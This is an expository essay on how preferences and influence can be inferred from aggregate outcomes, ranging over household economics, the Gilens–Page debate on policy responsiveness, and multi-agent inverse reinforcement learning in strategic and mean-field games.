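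A model that fits the data well can still be wrong about the members. In their 2005 paper on identification, Chiappori and Ekeland describe a model of a couple's working hours whose formulas let an economist estimate every preference and weight. Other formulas would fit the same behaviour exactly but could lead to different advice about who gains from a policy, so the advice depends on which formulas the economist assumes, and the data can't determine that choice.

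Efficiency is also an assumption, although the evidence for it is fairly good. Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2026), in *Individual-Level Inequality*, cite supporting evidence from farm households in Burkina Faso and from a study of Kenyan couples in which the efficient model did better than one where each spouse acts independently. They also mention evidence that household members hide income or spending from each other, which could make an efficient agreement hard to reach.

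### A benefit that moved from fathers to mothers

The best-known evidence against the unitary model comes from a change in British child benefits. Until April 1977, families received support for children partly through a tax allowance, and most of the money went to the higher earner, usually the father. The government then replaced this with a tax-free benefit paid to the mother. The benefit was worth about 8% of average male earnings for a family with two children.

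Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales (1997) used a national spending survey to compare families before and after the change. They looked at spending on women's and children's clothing, each as a ratio to spending on men's clothing. According to Browning and colleagues, both ratios rose significantly.

A household that acted as a single agent would spend a pound the same way whether it arrived in the mother's account or the father's. In the collective model, which parent receives the payment is a distribution factor, so moving it to mothers can increase their say in what the household buys. The reform is stronger evidence than a comparison of couples in which wives earn different amounts, because families didn't choose which parent would receive the new benefit, whereas wives who earn more may also have different tastes.

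The reform wasn't a perfect experiment, because it also left some families with more money overall, and even a household that acted as a single agent might spend extra money on children's clothes. Julie Hotchkiss objected in 2005 that women in childless couples seemed to spend more on clothing in the same period, although they received no child benefit. Jennifer Ward-Batts answered in 2008 that the timing in that comparison didn't match the reform and supported the original finding with data on individual households. Browning and colleagues find her reply convincing.

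A South African pension reform gives similar evidence. Esther Duflo found that when a grandmother received the pension, the health of girls in the family improved greatly, while the same payment to a grandfather had no significant effect. Many other studies have rejected the unitary model, but Browning and colleagues suspect that journals are less interested in studies that find no effect. These results show that it matters who receives the money, but not that families use it efficiently.

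### Inequality inside households

Official statistics usually assume that members of a household share its resources equally, but surveys that record individual spending suggest that many households don't. Cherchye and colleagues report that in Japanese couples, the wife's private spending averaged 6.5% of the household total and the husband's 14.5%. The remaining 79% was not assigned to either. In Belgium, the woman's share of a couple's private spending ranged from about 35% in the lowest quarter of couples to 61% in the highest.

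Most surveys record only household totals, so economists have to estimate each person's share. The exclusion theorem isn't enough for this, because it may leave the level of each share unknown. One common method uses a good that surveys do record separately for each person, again usually clothing, and assumes that people have similar tastes for it. As a household gets richer, the fraction of its budget spent on each person's clothing changes, and it changes more for whoever controls more of the money. If it changes by 1.2 percentage points for the man and 0.8 for the woman, his estimated share of the household's resources is 60% and hers is 40%.

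Estimates of poverty and inequality made this way can differ greatly from official figures. In Malawi, a 2013 study put the poverty rate at 91% if household members shared equally. With estimated shares, the rate was about 60% for men, 85% for women and over 95% for children. Among American couples without children, 11% of households were below the poverty line, but between 15% and 18% of individuals were. In the United Kingdom, ignoring inequality within households understated inequality in individual consumption by about half.

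The Malawi figures depend on the assumption of similar tastes. If fathers' spending on clothes responds more to extra money because they care more about clothes, the method will exaggerate their share of everything else. The American figures rely less on such assumptions, which is partly why they are given as a range. *The revealed preference approach to collective consumption behavior* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2007) shows that economists can get bounds by working out which divisions of the purchases would make each member's choices consistent.

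### What happens in large groups

The two-person form of the Slutsky matrix is informative because it allows only one pattern of deviation from symmetry. Each additional member adds another pattern. Once there are at least as many members as goods, the patterns can combine to produce any matrix, so total purchases can no longer be used to test the model.

Economists had found a similar limit for whole markets in the 1970s. A person's *excess demand* for a good is the amount they want minus the amount they already own. In 1973, Hugo Sonnenschein asked what total excess demand must look like if every individual is rational. Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu soon showed that, in a large enough economy, it has to satisfy only a few basic conditions:

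- It changes smoothly with prices.
- It stays the same if all prices double.
- The total value of what people want to buy equals the total value of what they want to sell.

The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem shows that any function that meets these conditions can be produced by some population of rational consumers, at least over a range of prices that stays away from zero. Debreu's version needs only as many consumers as goods. Total demand for bread could therefore rise with its price over part of the range, even if every consumer is rational.

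Chiappori and Ekeland (2011), in *New Developments in Aggregation Economics*, argue that the theory of whole markets makes testable predictions if researchers know what each person owned before trading and can see how prices change when those holdings change. In general, such data can also identify individual preferences. If researchers know only the total holdings, the theory makes no testable predictions. Chiappori and Ekeland therefore think some economists were too pessimistic in concluding that theories of whole markets can't be tested.

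### The representative consumer

Since a large group's demand can have almost any form, it can look like the demand of one rational person. Economists call this imaginary person a *representative consumer*, and many models of whole economies rely on one. The assumption is safest when a group's purchases depend only on its total income. Giovanni Antonelli showed in 1886 that this happens only if an extra pound would be spent on the same goods whoever received it, a condition that spending surveys contradict.

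Even when a representative consumer exists, it may be a bad guide to what the members want. Chiappori and Ekeland cite examples by Michael Jerison and by James Dow and Sérgio Werlang in which a reform benefits the representative consumer but makes every member worse off. Alan Kirman repeated the warning in 1992.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Ann and Bob buy only fish and bread, each with their own money. Bread always costs £1. Fish costs £1 in the first two months and £4 in the third. Ann's and Bob's incomes also change.

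| Month | Ann | Bob | Total | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 fish, 5 loaves | 5 fish, 5 loaves | 10 fish, 10 loaves | £20 |
| 2 | 5 fish, 9 loaves | 2 fish, 5 loaves | 7 fish, 14 loaves | £21 |
| 3 | 4 fish, 7 loaves | 4 fish, 7 loaves | 8 fish, 14 loaves | £46 |

An economist who sees only the totals can explain them as one person's choices. In month 2, this person could have bought the month 1 basket for £20 but spent £21 on a different one, and so must prefer the month 2 basket. The month 3 basket is better still, with one more fish and just as much bread. The totals are consistent with this ranking because each later basket was too expensive in the earlier months.

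But suppose Ann and Bob would each rather have a fifth fish than two more loaves. Then both prefer month 1 to month 3, the reverse of the representative consumer's ranking. Their choices are consistent with this, since in month 3 each had only £23 and the month 1 basket would have cost £25.

The totals are misleading because different people gained at each step. In month 2, Ann gained while Bob lost. In month 3, Bob recovered some of his loss, but Ann lost more than she had gained. Each step looks like an improvement for the imaginary consumer, but Ann and Bob both end up worse off than they started.

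## Telling influence apart from agreement

Sometimes surveys have already recorded what people want, and the open question is whose wishes the outcome follows. In the thermostat example, an observer who knows both people's wishes, a and b, can usually calculate the first person's influence weight:

w = (setting − b) / (a − b)

If both people want the same temperature, though, every weight still fits. Near-agreement is almost as bad, because no measurement is exact. Suppose the thermostat reads 21 but could be wrong by 0.2 degrees either way.

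| First person wants | Second person wants | Weights that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 18 | 0.47 to 0.53 |
| 22 | 20 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 21.2 | 20.8 | 0 to 1 |

With many outcomes, a researcher can estimate both groups' weights by regression. The estimates are less precise when the groups' preferences are *collinear*, meaning they rise and fall together. If the preferences correlate at 0.94, the researcher needs almost nine times as many outcomes for the same precision as if they were uncorrelated.

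### Whose preferences does US policy follow?

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page studied 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about whether people favoured a change in national policy, and checked whether each change happened within four years. They estimated support among people with the median income, whom they call average citizens, and among people at the 90th percentile (a household income of about $146,000 in 2012), their stand-in for the economic elite. They also counted how many powerful interest groups were for and against each change.

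| | Estimated effect alone | Estimated effect beside the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

In the combined model, a policy change has about a 30% chance of happening whether few or many average citizens favour it. When support among the affluent rises from 20% to 80%, the chance rises from 18% to 45%. Gilens and Page conclude that average citizens have little or no independent influence.

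The estimate for interest groups changed little because their positions were almost uncorrelated with either income group's preferences. The two income groups' preferences correlated at 0.78, so it is much harder to tell which of them influenced the outcomes.

### Causing an outcome and getting what you want

A group has influence if a change in what it wants would change the outcome while everyone else's wishes stayed the same. If two people share a thermostat and both want 21 degrees, but only the first person's wish counts, the second is comfortable but has no influence. An observer can see this only if the second person starts wanting 18 and the thermostat stays at 21.

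Gilens and Page therefore describe average citizens as "coincidental beneficiaries", who often get what they want because the affluent want it too. Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), argues that this happens even when the two groups seem to differ. Their levels of support differed by more than 10 percentage points on only 18% of policies. Even on those policies, the two groups' support correlated at 0.68, so the policies that one group liked best were mostly the ones that the other liked best. If policymakers had followed average citizens and ignored the affluent, policy would have been much the same.

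Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, replied that influencing policy is different from agreeing with it, and reported that the affluent were twice as likely to get policies they strongly favoured. Enns (2015), in *Reconsidering the Middle*, answered that this finding came from 5.1% of the data, and that equal treatment would have changed only about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004. Both points can be true, because a small number of changed outcomes shows that the groups mostly agreed but doesn't show that the middle had any influence.

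### How much depends on the correlation

The raw correlation between the two income groups' preferences was 0.94. Gilens and Page reduced it to 0.78 after estimating how much of the similarity came from survey errors that affected both groups, such as those a leading question might cause.

A rough calculation shows how much this adjustment matters. If the two groups' preferences are equally spread out and correlate at ρ, the effect of average citizens beside the affluent is

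(0.64 − ρ·0.81) / (1 − ρ²)

and swapping 0.64 and 0.81 gives the effect of the affluent. Interest groups can be left out because they are nearly uncorrelated with both.

| Correlation | Average citizens | Affluent citizens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| 0.85 | −0.17 | 0.96 |
| 0.94 | −1.04 | 1.79 |

The second row is close to the published estimates. The last would mean that a policy becomes much less likely when average citizens support it, which is hard to believe. (A different correction would also change the 0.64 and 0.81, so the other rows are only a guide.)

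Similar results appear in Europe. The *Unequal Democracies online appendix* (2023) pools data from Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. The estimated effect of middle-income support is −0.611 when the model also includes the preferences of the affluent, but 0.793 when it includes those of the poor instead. These estimates have opposite signs, so they can't both measure middle earners' influence. More likely, policies that appealed more to richer people were more likely to pass, and this appeared in each model as an effect of the richer group's support.

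Bashir (2015) used simulated data to argue that the American estimates were unreliable. Even when average citizens had a true effect of 0.41, the method gave a near-zero estimate in more than 20% of trials. Gilens objected that collinearity makes estimates less precise without biasing them, and that the simulation was faulty. Bashir had kept only about 5% of the simulated data sets, those in which each group's effect, estimated alone, was close to the published figure. Without this filter, and without a step that shrank the true effects, fewer than 1% of trials gave a near-zero estimate.

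Gilens seems to be right about this. As the formula shows, the separate effects and the correlation largely determine the combined estimates, so the filter pushed the results towards those of Gilens and Page. But his reply doesn't remove the doubt about the 0.78.

### Who wins when the groups disagree?

In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien re-examined the same 1,779 policies and found 185 that a majority of one group favoured and a majority of the other opposed. The majorities agreed on the other 1,594, or 89.6%.

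| Middle-income majority | Rich majority | Policies | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against | Against | 616 | 23.2% |
| For | Against | 78 | 25.6% |
| Against | For | 107 | 37.4% |
| For | For | 978 | 39.4% |

When the rich and the middle class disagreed, the rich got their way 98 times and the middle class 87 times (47%). Branham and colleagues call this nearly a coin flip and conclude that the rich don't dominate.

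A nearly even split isn't evidence of equal influence, though. About 32% of the 185 policies passed. If neither group had mattered and 32% of the policies each group favored had passed, the middle would still have won about 53% of the time, because it opposed change more often.

The adoption rates are more informative. Whatever the other group wanted, the adoption rate was about 14 percentage points higher when a majority of the rich were in favour, but only about 2 points higher when a majority of middle-income people were. Gilens and Page reported the same pattern, although these figures come from their critics' counts.

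However, the difference between the first two rows rests on few cases. Its 95% interval runs from about −8 to 13 points, so middle-income support could matter a good deal. Some of the cases also overlap. Bashir points out that at least nine questions concerned NAFTA, the North American trade agreement, and that each counts as a separate victory for the wealthy. If all nine are among the 107, counting NAFTA once would lower the 37.4% to 32.3%.

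The poor did worst. Of 70 policies that only they favoured, 13 (19%) passed, compared with 24% of the policies that no group favoured.

### The 2026 challenge

Some of Gilens's earlier analyses covered only policies where two groups' support differed by more than 10 points. In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, Enns (2026) argues that this restriction can hide a group's influence through Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined.

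For example, suppose the rich like some policies more than the poor do, the poor like the rest more, and the middle row contains equal numbers of each kind.

| Support among the poor | Adopted, if the rich like it more | Adopted, if the poor like it more | Adopted, both kinds together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | no such policies | 35% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 35% |
| 80% | no such policies | 35% | 35% |

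Within each kind, 30 points more support among the poor raises the chance of adoption by 15 points. In the last column, their support seems to make no difference.

Enns simulated data in which the preferences of the poor and the affluent had equal effects of 0.164. Gilens's method typically gave estimates of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, nearly the same as the 0.02 and 0.46 that Gilens found in the real data.

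The simulation doesn't quite model equal influence, however. To match the real data, Enns made policies more likely to pass if the affluent liked them more than the poor did. If that advantage exists because policymakers favour the affluent, it is a form of unequal influence. Enns discusses this possibility but thinks the advantage may come from something else, such as business lobbying or politicians' own views. The advantage also applied to policies that most affluent people opposed. In 1981, for example, only 24% of the affluent favoured supplying weapons to China, but that was twice the share among the poor.

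Correcting for the paradox doesn't reveal who has influence either. When Enns simulated policy that followed only the affluent, the corrected method gave effects of 0.31 for the poor and 0.32 for the affluent. When policy followed only the poor, the estimates were almost identical. Enns concludes that the data can't show whether policymakers ignore the poor or the middle.

Enns also argues that Gilens and Page's combined model is too sensitive to the correction for survey error, which was probably too large. In the rough calculation above, a smaller correction makes the estimate for average citizens more negative. That is a reason to distrust the model, but not evidence that average citizens have influence.

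The data can support a less specific claim. When Enns treated the public as one group, its preferences predicted policy at least as well as those of business groups. The two sets of preferences are nearly uncorrelated, so a regression can separate them. But the public's overall preferences correlate at 0.95 or more with those of poor, middle-income and affluent people, so the result doesn't show which members of the public mattered.

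### Inferring a government's values from its taxes

Economists sometimes try to infer weights from a policy itself. Standard tax theory starts with how much a government values an extra pound for each income group and works out the best tax schedule. The *inverse-optimum method* starts with the actual schedule, assumes that it is the best one by the government's own standards, and works out the values. For the top tax rate, the formula is

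g = 1 − a·e·τ/(1 − τ)

Here g is the value the government puts on a pound for a top earner, compared with a pound of public revenue. The tax rate on each extra pound of income above a threshold is τ. The elasticity e is the percentage by which top earners' income falls when the share they keep of each extra pound falls by 1%. Finally, a is top earners' average income divided by the difference between that average and the threshold.

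Suppose the top rate is 50% on income above £100,000, top earners average £300,000, and e is 0.25. Then a is 1.5. Raising the rate by 1 point would cost a typical top earner £2,000. But that person would keep 49p of each extra pound instead of 50p, a fall of 2%, and so would earn 0.5% less, or £1,500. The government would lose £750 in tax on those earnings, so it would gain only £1,250 overall. If it is content with the present rate, it must value £1,250 of revenue as much as £2,000 in the top earner's hands, so the estimate of g is 1,250/2,000, or 0.625.

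This estimate describes the government's values only if somebody chose the rate to suit those values. The rate might instead be a compromise between a party that wanted 40% and one that wanted 60%. By the same formula, the first party's g would be 0.75 and the second's about 0.44, so 0.625 would describe neither. The legislators might also have misjudged how people respond to taxes. If they believed e was 0.5, their choice of 50% would imply a g of 0.25. We can't tell from the tax schedule alone which of these explanations is right.

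### What would identify influence

The most direct evidence of influence comes from many cases in which groups want clearly different things and nothing else favours one side. Strong Democrats and strong Republicans disagree more often than income groups do. In the 1999–2002 surveys that Enns examined in 2015, support among these partisans differed by at least 10 points on 72% of policies. But Republicans controlled much of the government in those years, so policy could have matched Republican voters' wishes because the politicians shared them.

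The other source is a change in power while preferences stay fixed, as with the distribution factors that economists use to study households. In the thermostat example,

change in setting = change in w × (a − b)

If the first person's weight rises by 0.25, the setting rises by 1.5 degrees when the two people want 24 and 18 degrees, but by only 0.1 degrees when they want 21.2 and 20.8. We can therefore learn little from a shift in power unless people disagree.

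In politics, people with power can change what others want. Gilens and Page note that interest groups and policymakers put considerable effort into shaping public opinion. If they succeed, average and affluent citizens may agree partly because of this influence, and a study that compares their preferences with policy would not detect it.

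## Outcomes of strategic interaction: when the state reflects nobody's wishes

When people respond to each other's choices, they can end up with an outcome that none of them wanted. An influence weight measures how far an outcome follows one person's wishes, so using one assumes that the outcome follows somebody's.

### Two herders and a bare pasture

Suppose two herders share a pasture, and each keeps either three or four cows. With six cows in total, the grass stays green and each cow earns its owner £60 a year. With seven, the grass thins and each cow earns £50. With eight, the ground is bare and each cow earns £40. The table gives the first herder's income, then the second's.

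| | Second keeps 3 | Second keeps 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First keeps 3 | £180, £180 | £150, £200 |
| First keeps 4 | £200, £150 | £160, £160 |

The first herder earns more with four cows, whatever the second does. The second is in the same position, so both keep four and the pasture goes bare. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither can do better by changing alone. Yet each would earn £20 more if both kept three cows.

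Suppose a machine assumes that the pasture has one owner, much as the one-human method assumes one resident. An owner who wanted only money would keep six cows, which earn £360 in all, compared with £350 for seven and £320 for eight. The machine therefore has to reject the true explanation. It might conclude instead that the owner values each cow at £30 or more beyond what it earns, or would give up at least £40 for bare ground. If the machine then took charge of the pasture, it would keep the ground bare.

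This is worse than the thermostat problem, where the truth was at least among the explanations that fit.

An observer who knows there are two herders can avoid this mistake but still learns little. From the eight cows, the observer can infer that each herder prefers keeping four cows to keeping three when the other keeps four. The observer can't infer how either would feel if both cut back, because that never happened.

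Economists who use the collective model of the household exclude such outcomes by assuming efficiency. The assumption seems reasonable for a couple who can discuss their budget every week, but less so for strangers who share a fishery.

### Schelling's divided neighbourhoods

In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), the economist Thomas Schelling showed how mild preferences about neighbours can produce sharply divided neighbourhoods. In the best-known version of his model, two kinds of people live on a board of squares, some of them empty. Each person has up to eight neighbours in the surrounding squares and is content if at least a certain share of them are of their own kind. Anyone who isn't content moves to the nearest empty square where they would be.

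Schelling tried thresholds such as a half and a third. With a threshold of a half, a random mixture typically turned into large blocks of one kind, although everyone would have accepted an even mix. The blocks form because each move changes other people's neighbourhoods. Someone who moves leaves old neighbours of the same kind with one fewer like neighbour, and may become an unlike neighbour to people in the new place. Some of those affected may then fall below their thresholds and move too.

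The final pattern is weak evidence of what people wanted. Take a full board, eight squares by eight, with equal numbers of each kind.

| Arrangement | Average share of like neighbours | Lowest share for anyone | Shared thresholds that leave everyone content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating, like a chessboard | 45% | 33% | 0 to 33% |
| One kind on the left, the other on the right | 90% | 60% | 0 to 60% |

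If everyone has a threshold of a third, everyone is content in both arrangements. The divided board is consistent with any shared threshold up to 60%, though an observer might conclude from it that people want nine in ten of their neighbours to be like them. It is consistent even with a threshold of zero, if somebody else decided where people would live. The chessboard is more informative because it rules out every shared threshold above a third.

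### Which side of the road?

The same preferences can support several equilibria. Suppose two drivers each get 1 if they pass safely and 0 if they crash. They pass safely if both keep left or if both keep right, so each is an equilibrium. British and French drivers could have identical preferences and still drive on different sides.

People can settle on an equilibrium that isn't the one they like best. Even if every driver found driving on the right more comfortable, so that passing there was worth 1.2 instead of 1, keeping left would still be an equilibrium, because a driver who switched alone would crash.

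*Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2020) studies the opposite problem. A robot is given the objectives of the people around it, which are to reach their destinations slowly, with little effort and without collisions, but not the side on which each pair will pass. The robot computes many equilibria from different starting guesses, then gives more weight to those that match how people are moving. In simulations, this made its predictions more accurate and helped everyone better meet their objectives.

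Peters and colleagues note that people may also have a cultural preference for one side. An observer who knows neither the preferences nor the equilibrium can't tell whether people pass on the left because they prefer it or out of habit.

### Working backwards from a game

*Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer rewards while accounting for these interactions. The observer knows or estimates how actions change the environment and sees what each agent does in each situation, which is far more information than a finished shared state provides. The observer then assumes that the agents are in some kind of equilibrium and solves for rewards under which their behavior would be one. In *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues divide this task into one problem per agent.

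Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difficulty with two hunters who each choose between stag and hare. In one version, each gets 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare and 0 if they choose differently. The observer has to infer eight rewards, one for each hunter in each of the four possible outcomes. Seeing both hunt stag shows only that neither would gain by switching alone. This means that each hunter's reward when both hunt stag is at least as high as their reward for hunting hare while the other hunts stag. Each hunter's other two rewards could take any value.

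One set of rewards that fits gives each hunter 2 if both hunt stag and −10 if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets −1 and the hare hunter gets 2. Under these rewards, one hunting stag while the other hunts hare is also an equilibrium. A machine that learned these rewards might steer the hunters to that outcome, where both would actually get 0.

Freihaut and Ramponi prove that, in games that unfold over time, the loss from such a mistake can be of the same order as the total reward at stake, even if the observer knows the agents' strategies exactly.

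Assuming that people are in an exact equilibrium also makes it hard to learn from data which payoffs are possible. If a herder always keeps four cows, four must be at least as good as three. But if the herder keeps three cows one year in a million, the two must be equally good, because nobody in an exact equilibrium ever picks a worse option. No realistic record could distinguish these cases, though they allow very different payoffs. Barbara and colleagues prove that this makes the set of possible payoffs unlearnable in general. They avoid the problem by assuming that players use every option they ever choose reasonably often, or by allowing approximate equilibria.

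### More unknowns than equations

Much recent work assumes a *quantal response equilibrium* instead. Each player usually picks the better action but sometimes errs, as in the Boltzmann model, and allows for the other players' errors too. In a one-shot game between two players, this means

κ · ln(P(a) / P(a′)) = average of R(a, b) − average of R(a′, b)

Here P(a) is the probability that a player takes action a, R is that player's reward, and κ measures how random the choices are. The averages are over b, the other player's action.

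If κ is 1, the two hunters each choose stag about 94% of the time. Let d be how much more a hunter gets from stag than from hare when the partner hunts stag, and let e be the same difference when the partner hunts hare. The observer knows that

0.94·d + 0.06·e = 2.76

The true values are d = 3 and e = −1, but d = 2.94 with e = 0 and d = 2.87 with e = 1 also fit. The observer can tell that hunting stag is the better choice on average, but not what a hunter would prefer if the partner hunted hares.

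Freihaut and Ramponi explain why this happens in general. Each player chooses only their own action, but their reward depends on everyone's. If two players have ten actions each, each player's reward has 100 entries in each situation, one for each pair of actions, but observing that player's behaviour gives only nine equations. With four players and five actions each, there are 625 entries and four equations. The observer can therefore recover only the average reward for each action, given what the other players currently do.

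A zero-sum game, in which one player gains whatever the other loses, helps a little because the second player's behaviour adds nine more equations about the same 100 entries.

In games that aren't zero-sum, whether this kind of equilibrium is unique depends on how randomly the players choose, though Freihaut and Ramponi favour it partly because they take it to be unique. With κ at 1, the stag hunt has one such equilibrium. With κ at 0.25, both hunters nearly always choose stag in one equilibrium and choose it about 3% of the time in another. The less randomly people choose, the more an observer has to worry again about which convention they have settled on.

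### Assumptions that make the rewards recoverable

In the published version of their paper, Freihaut and Ramponi prove that the rewards are identified, up to a constant, if they are *linearly separable*:

R(a, b) = R₁(a) + R₂(b)

This means the value of a player's action doesn't depend on what the other player does. The assumption is strong because it excludes the situations that make games hard to interpret. In the commons, a fourth cow adds £20 to a herder's income if the other herder keeps three, but only £10 if the other keeps four. Likewise, driving on the left is a good idea only if other people do it.

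Another option is to assume that a few known features determine the payoffs. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for zero-sum games, giving each feature a weight. If the players have m and n actions, their behaviour gives m + n − 2 equations, and the weights are unique exactly when the number of independent equations equals the number of weights. If each player has ten actions, the observer can recover at most 18 weights. When the weights aren't unique, the method estimates the set of all weightings that fit the behaviour.

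Liao and colleagues also need to know κ, which measures how random the players' choices are, because doubling both κ and every payoff would leave behaviour unchanged. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) tries to infer the payoffs and the players' rationality together.

A machine that takes part in the game can learn more about a person's preferences by changing its own behaviour. If it always hunts stag, the person will choose stag about 95% of the time, so the machine can infer that d = 3. If it always hunts hare, the person will choose stag about 27% of the time, so it can infer that e = −1. It couldn't determine both values by playing a single fixed mixture of stag and hare.

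Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, turn this idea into an algorithm. A leader commits to a strategy, watches how a follower responds, and chooses the next strategy to be as informative as possible about the follower's reward. The leader aims to learn enough to lead well, even if part of the reward stays unknown. They prove that in some games no single fixed strategy is enough, however long the leader watches. With well-chosen strategies, the loss from misjudging the follower shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes about four times as many.

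In a simulated wildlife park, where rangers had to learn what poachers wanted, the algorithm did at least about as well as every other method tested. The guarantee covers two players, known features and a follower who responds to each strategy in the same slightly random way. Bergerault and colleagues leave games that unfold over time as an open problem. The approach also needs people who are still there to respond, so it can't help a machine that arrives after the herders have gone.

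### Self-interest, kindness and spite

So far each herder has cared only about their own income. Suppose instead that each wants to maximise their own income plus h times the other's. If one herder already has four cows, the other gains £10 by adding a fourth but reduces the first herder's income by £40. Adding the cow is worthwhile whenever 10 − 40h is at least zero, which means h is at most 0.25.

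An outcome of eight cows is therefore consistent with herders who care a little about each other, don't care at all, or want to ruin each other. The difference would matter to someone trying to negotiate a limit of three cows each. Herders with h = 0 would agree, since each would gain £20, but herders with h = −2 would refuse because each would count the other's £20 gain as a £40 loss.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to separate what agents want for themselves from how they feel about others. In a group of n agents, they write agent i's total reward as

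Rᵢ = rᵢ + hᵢ · (average of rₖ over the other n − 1 agents)

where rᵢ is what the agent wants for itself. An agent with hᵢ = 1 cares as much about the others' average reward as about its own, and one with hᵢ = −1 wants to harm them just as much.

They prove that an observer can recover every hᵢ exactly, and every rᵢ up to a constant, by seeing each agent in two groups that lead to sufficiently different behaviour. In a single group, changing what the agents are assumed to want for themselves might offset a change in one agent's assumed kindness, but the same adjustment wouldn't work in a group with different members. One more agent than the game has places is enough, since three groups can then include everyone at least twice.

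The theorem relies on some demanding assumptions. Agents must know what the others want, and each must be equally kind or hostile to everyone it meets. A parent who puts their own children first would violate the second assumption.

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested the idea only on simulated agents. In random three-player games, their best method's error in estimating h was 0.352 with data from one group and 0.024 with the same total amount of data from four different groups, on a scale where random guessing scores 1.

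In a second test, three simulated chefs worked in pairs and were slightly hostile to each other. Villin and Dimitrakakis inferred what each chef wanted, then replaced one chef with an AI partner whose kindness they could adjust. With their method, the partner behaved almost as it would have if given the true rewards. With a rival method, making the partner kinder didn't help the remaining chef and sometimes made things worse. They think this happened because the rival method didn't separate the chefs' own interests from their hostility.

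### Very large populations

The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, so none of these calculations would be practical for a city's traffic. *Mean-field games* simplify the problem by assuming that agents are interchangeable and that each responds only to the *mean field*, the share of the population in each state. A driver, for example, needs to know how busy the motorway is but not who is on it. In equilibrium, each agent's strategy is the best response to the mean field, and the mean field results from everyone using that strategy.

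*Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examines a method that Yang and colleagues proposed in 2018 for inferring rewards in mean field games. The method treats the whole population as one decision-maker, with the mean field as its state, everyone's strategy as its action, and the population's average reward as its reward. An observer can then apply ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

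Chen and colleagues show that this reduction is valid only if the agents fully cooperate, meaning that they all pursue the population's average reward. A single decision-maker would choose whatever is best on average, but agents who each pursue their own reward may settle on something worse.

Suppose drivers can take a coast road, which always takes an hour, or a motorway, which takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it. In equilibrium everyone takes the motorway and spends an hour on it, since switching to the coast road would save nobody any time. If half switched, the average journey would take 45 minutes. An observer who treated the drivers as one decision-maker could explain the empty coast road only by assuming they disliked it at least as much as an extra hour of driving.

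Chen and colleagues instead infer an individual's reward from individual behaviour. In simulations where agents didn't fully cooperate, their method recovered rewards better than the population-level approach. When agents did cooperate, it achieved similar results with less data.

More recent methods also work at the individual level, but they still fit a single reward function for everyone. In *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games*, Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2025) point out that drivers weigh time, fuel, tolls and risk differently, yet their model gives every driver the same reward function. That function can be complicated, which in a simulated traffic game cut the error in predicting drivers' behaviour to less than a tenth of a simpler model's. The method assumes that the drivers are in an equilibrium, but the equilibrium doesn't have to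 be unique.

Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, extend this work to agents who care about their average reward over the long run. They treat the mean field and the long-run averages of the relevant features as known. They choose the most random strategy that matches those averages, because many rewards can explain the same behaviour. In simulations of spreading malware and consumer choice, the resulting strategies closely matched the agents' behaviour. This match is enough to predict a population's behaviour under the same conditions, but it doesn't show that the method found the right reward.

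Like a representative consumer, a shared reward function can also hide disagreement. If two routes are equally fast, and half the drivers strongly prefer one while half strongly prefer the other, the model will make them all look indifferent, as the one-human model did with Alice and Bob. A planner who relied on it might see no harm in closing either route. The recordings may show that each driver takes the same route every day, but Anahtarci and colleagues average the recordings before inferring the reward.

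## How minority preferences are lost, and what data can recover them

Averaging hid the preferences of both groups of drivers equally because the groups were the same size. The preferences of a much smaller group are easier to lose, and they can disappear before anyone tries to estimate them.

### Outcomes that look the same at 51 to 49 and at 99 to 1

Suppose 100 people share an office and vote on whether to heat it to 22 degrees or 18. If k is the number who want 22, majority rule gives

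P(thermostat reads 22 | k) = 1 if k is more than 50, and 0 if k is less than 50

This is the *likelihood* of k, meaning the probability of the observed outcome if k were the true number. It is the same for every k from 51 to 100, so a reading of 22 shows which side won but not by how much. An observer who thought 51 and 99 equally probable before reading the thermostat should still think so afterwards. The likelihood also doesn't depend on anything else about the losing side, such as how uncomfortable they are.

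Other ways of deciding leave more evidence.

| How the office decides | 51 want 22, 49 want 18 | 99 want 22, 1 wants 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22 degrees | 22 degrees |
| Average of everyone's wish | 20.04 degrees | 21.96 degrees |
| A randomly chosen person sets it each day | 22 on 51% of days | 22 on 99% of days |

An observer can work out the split from the average only if they already know which two temperatures people want. Under the random rule, they can work it out without knowing this, but they need a long record.

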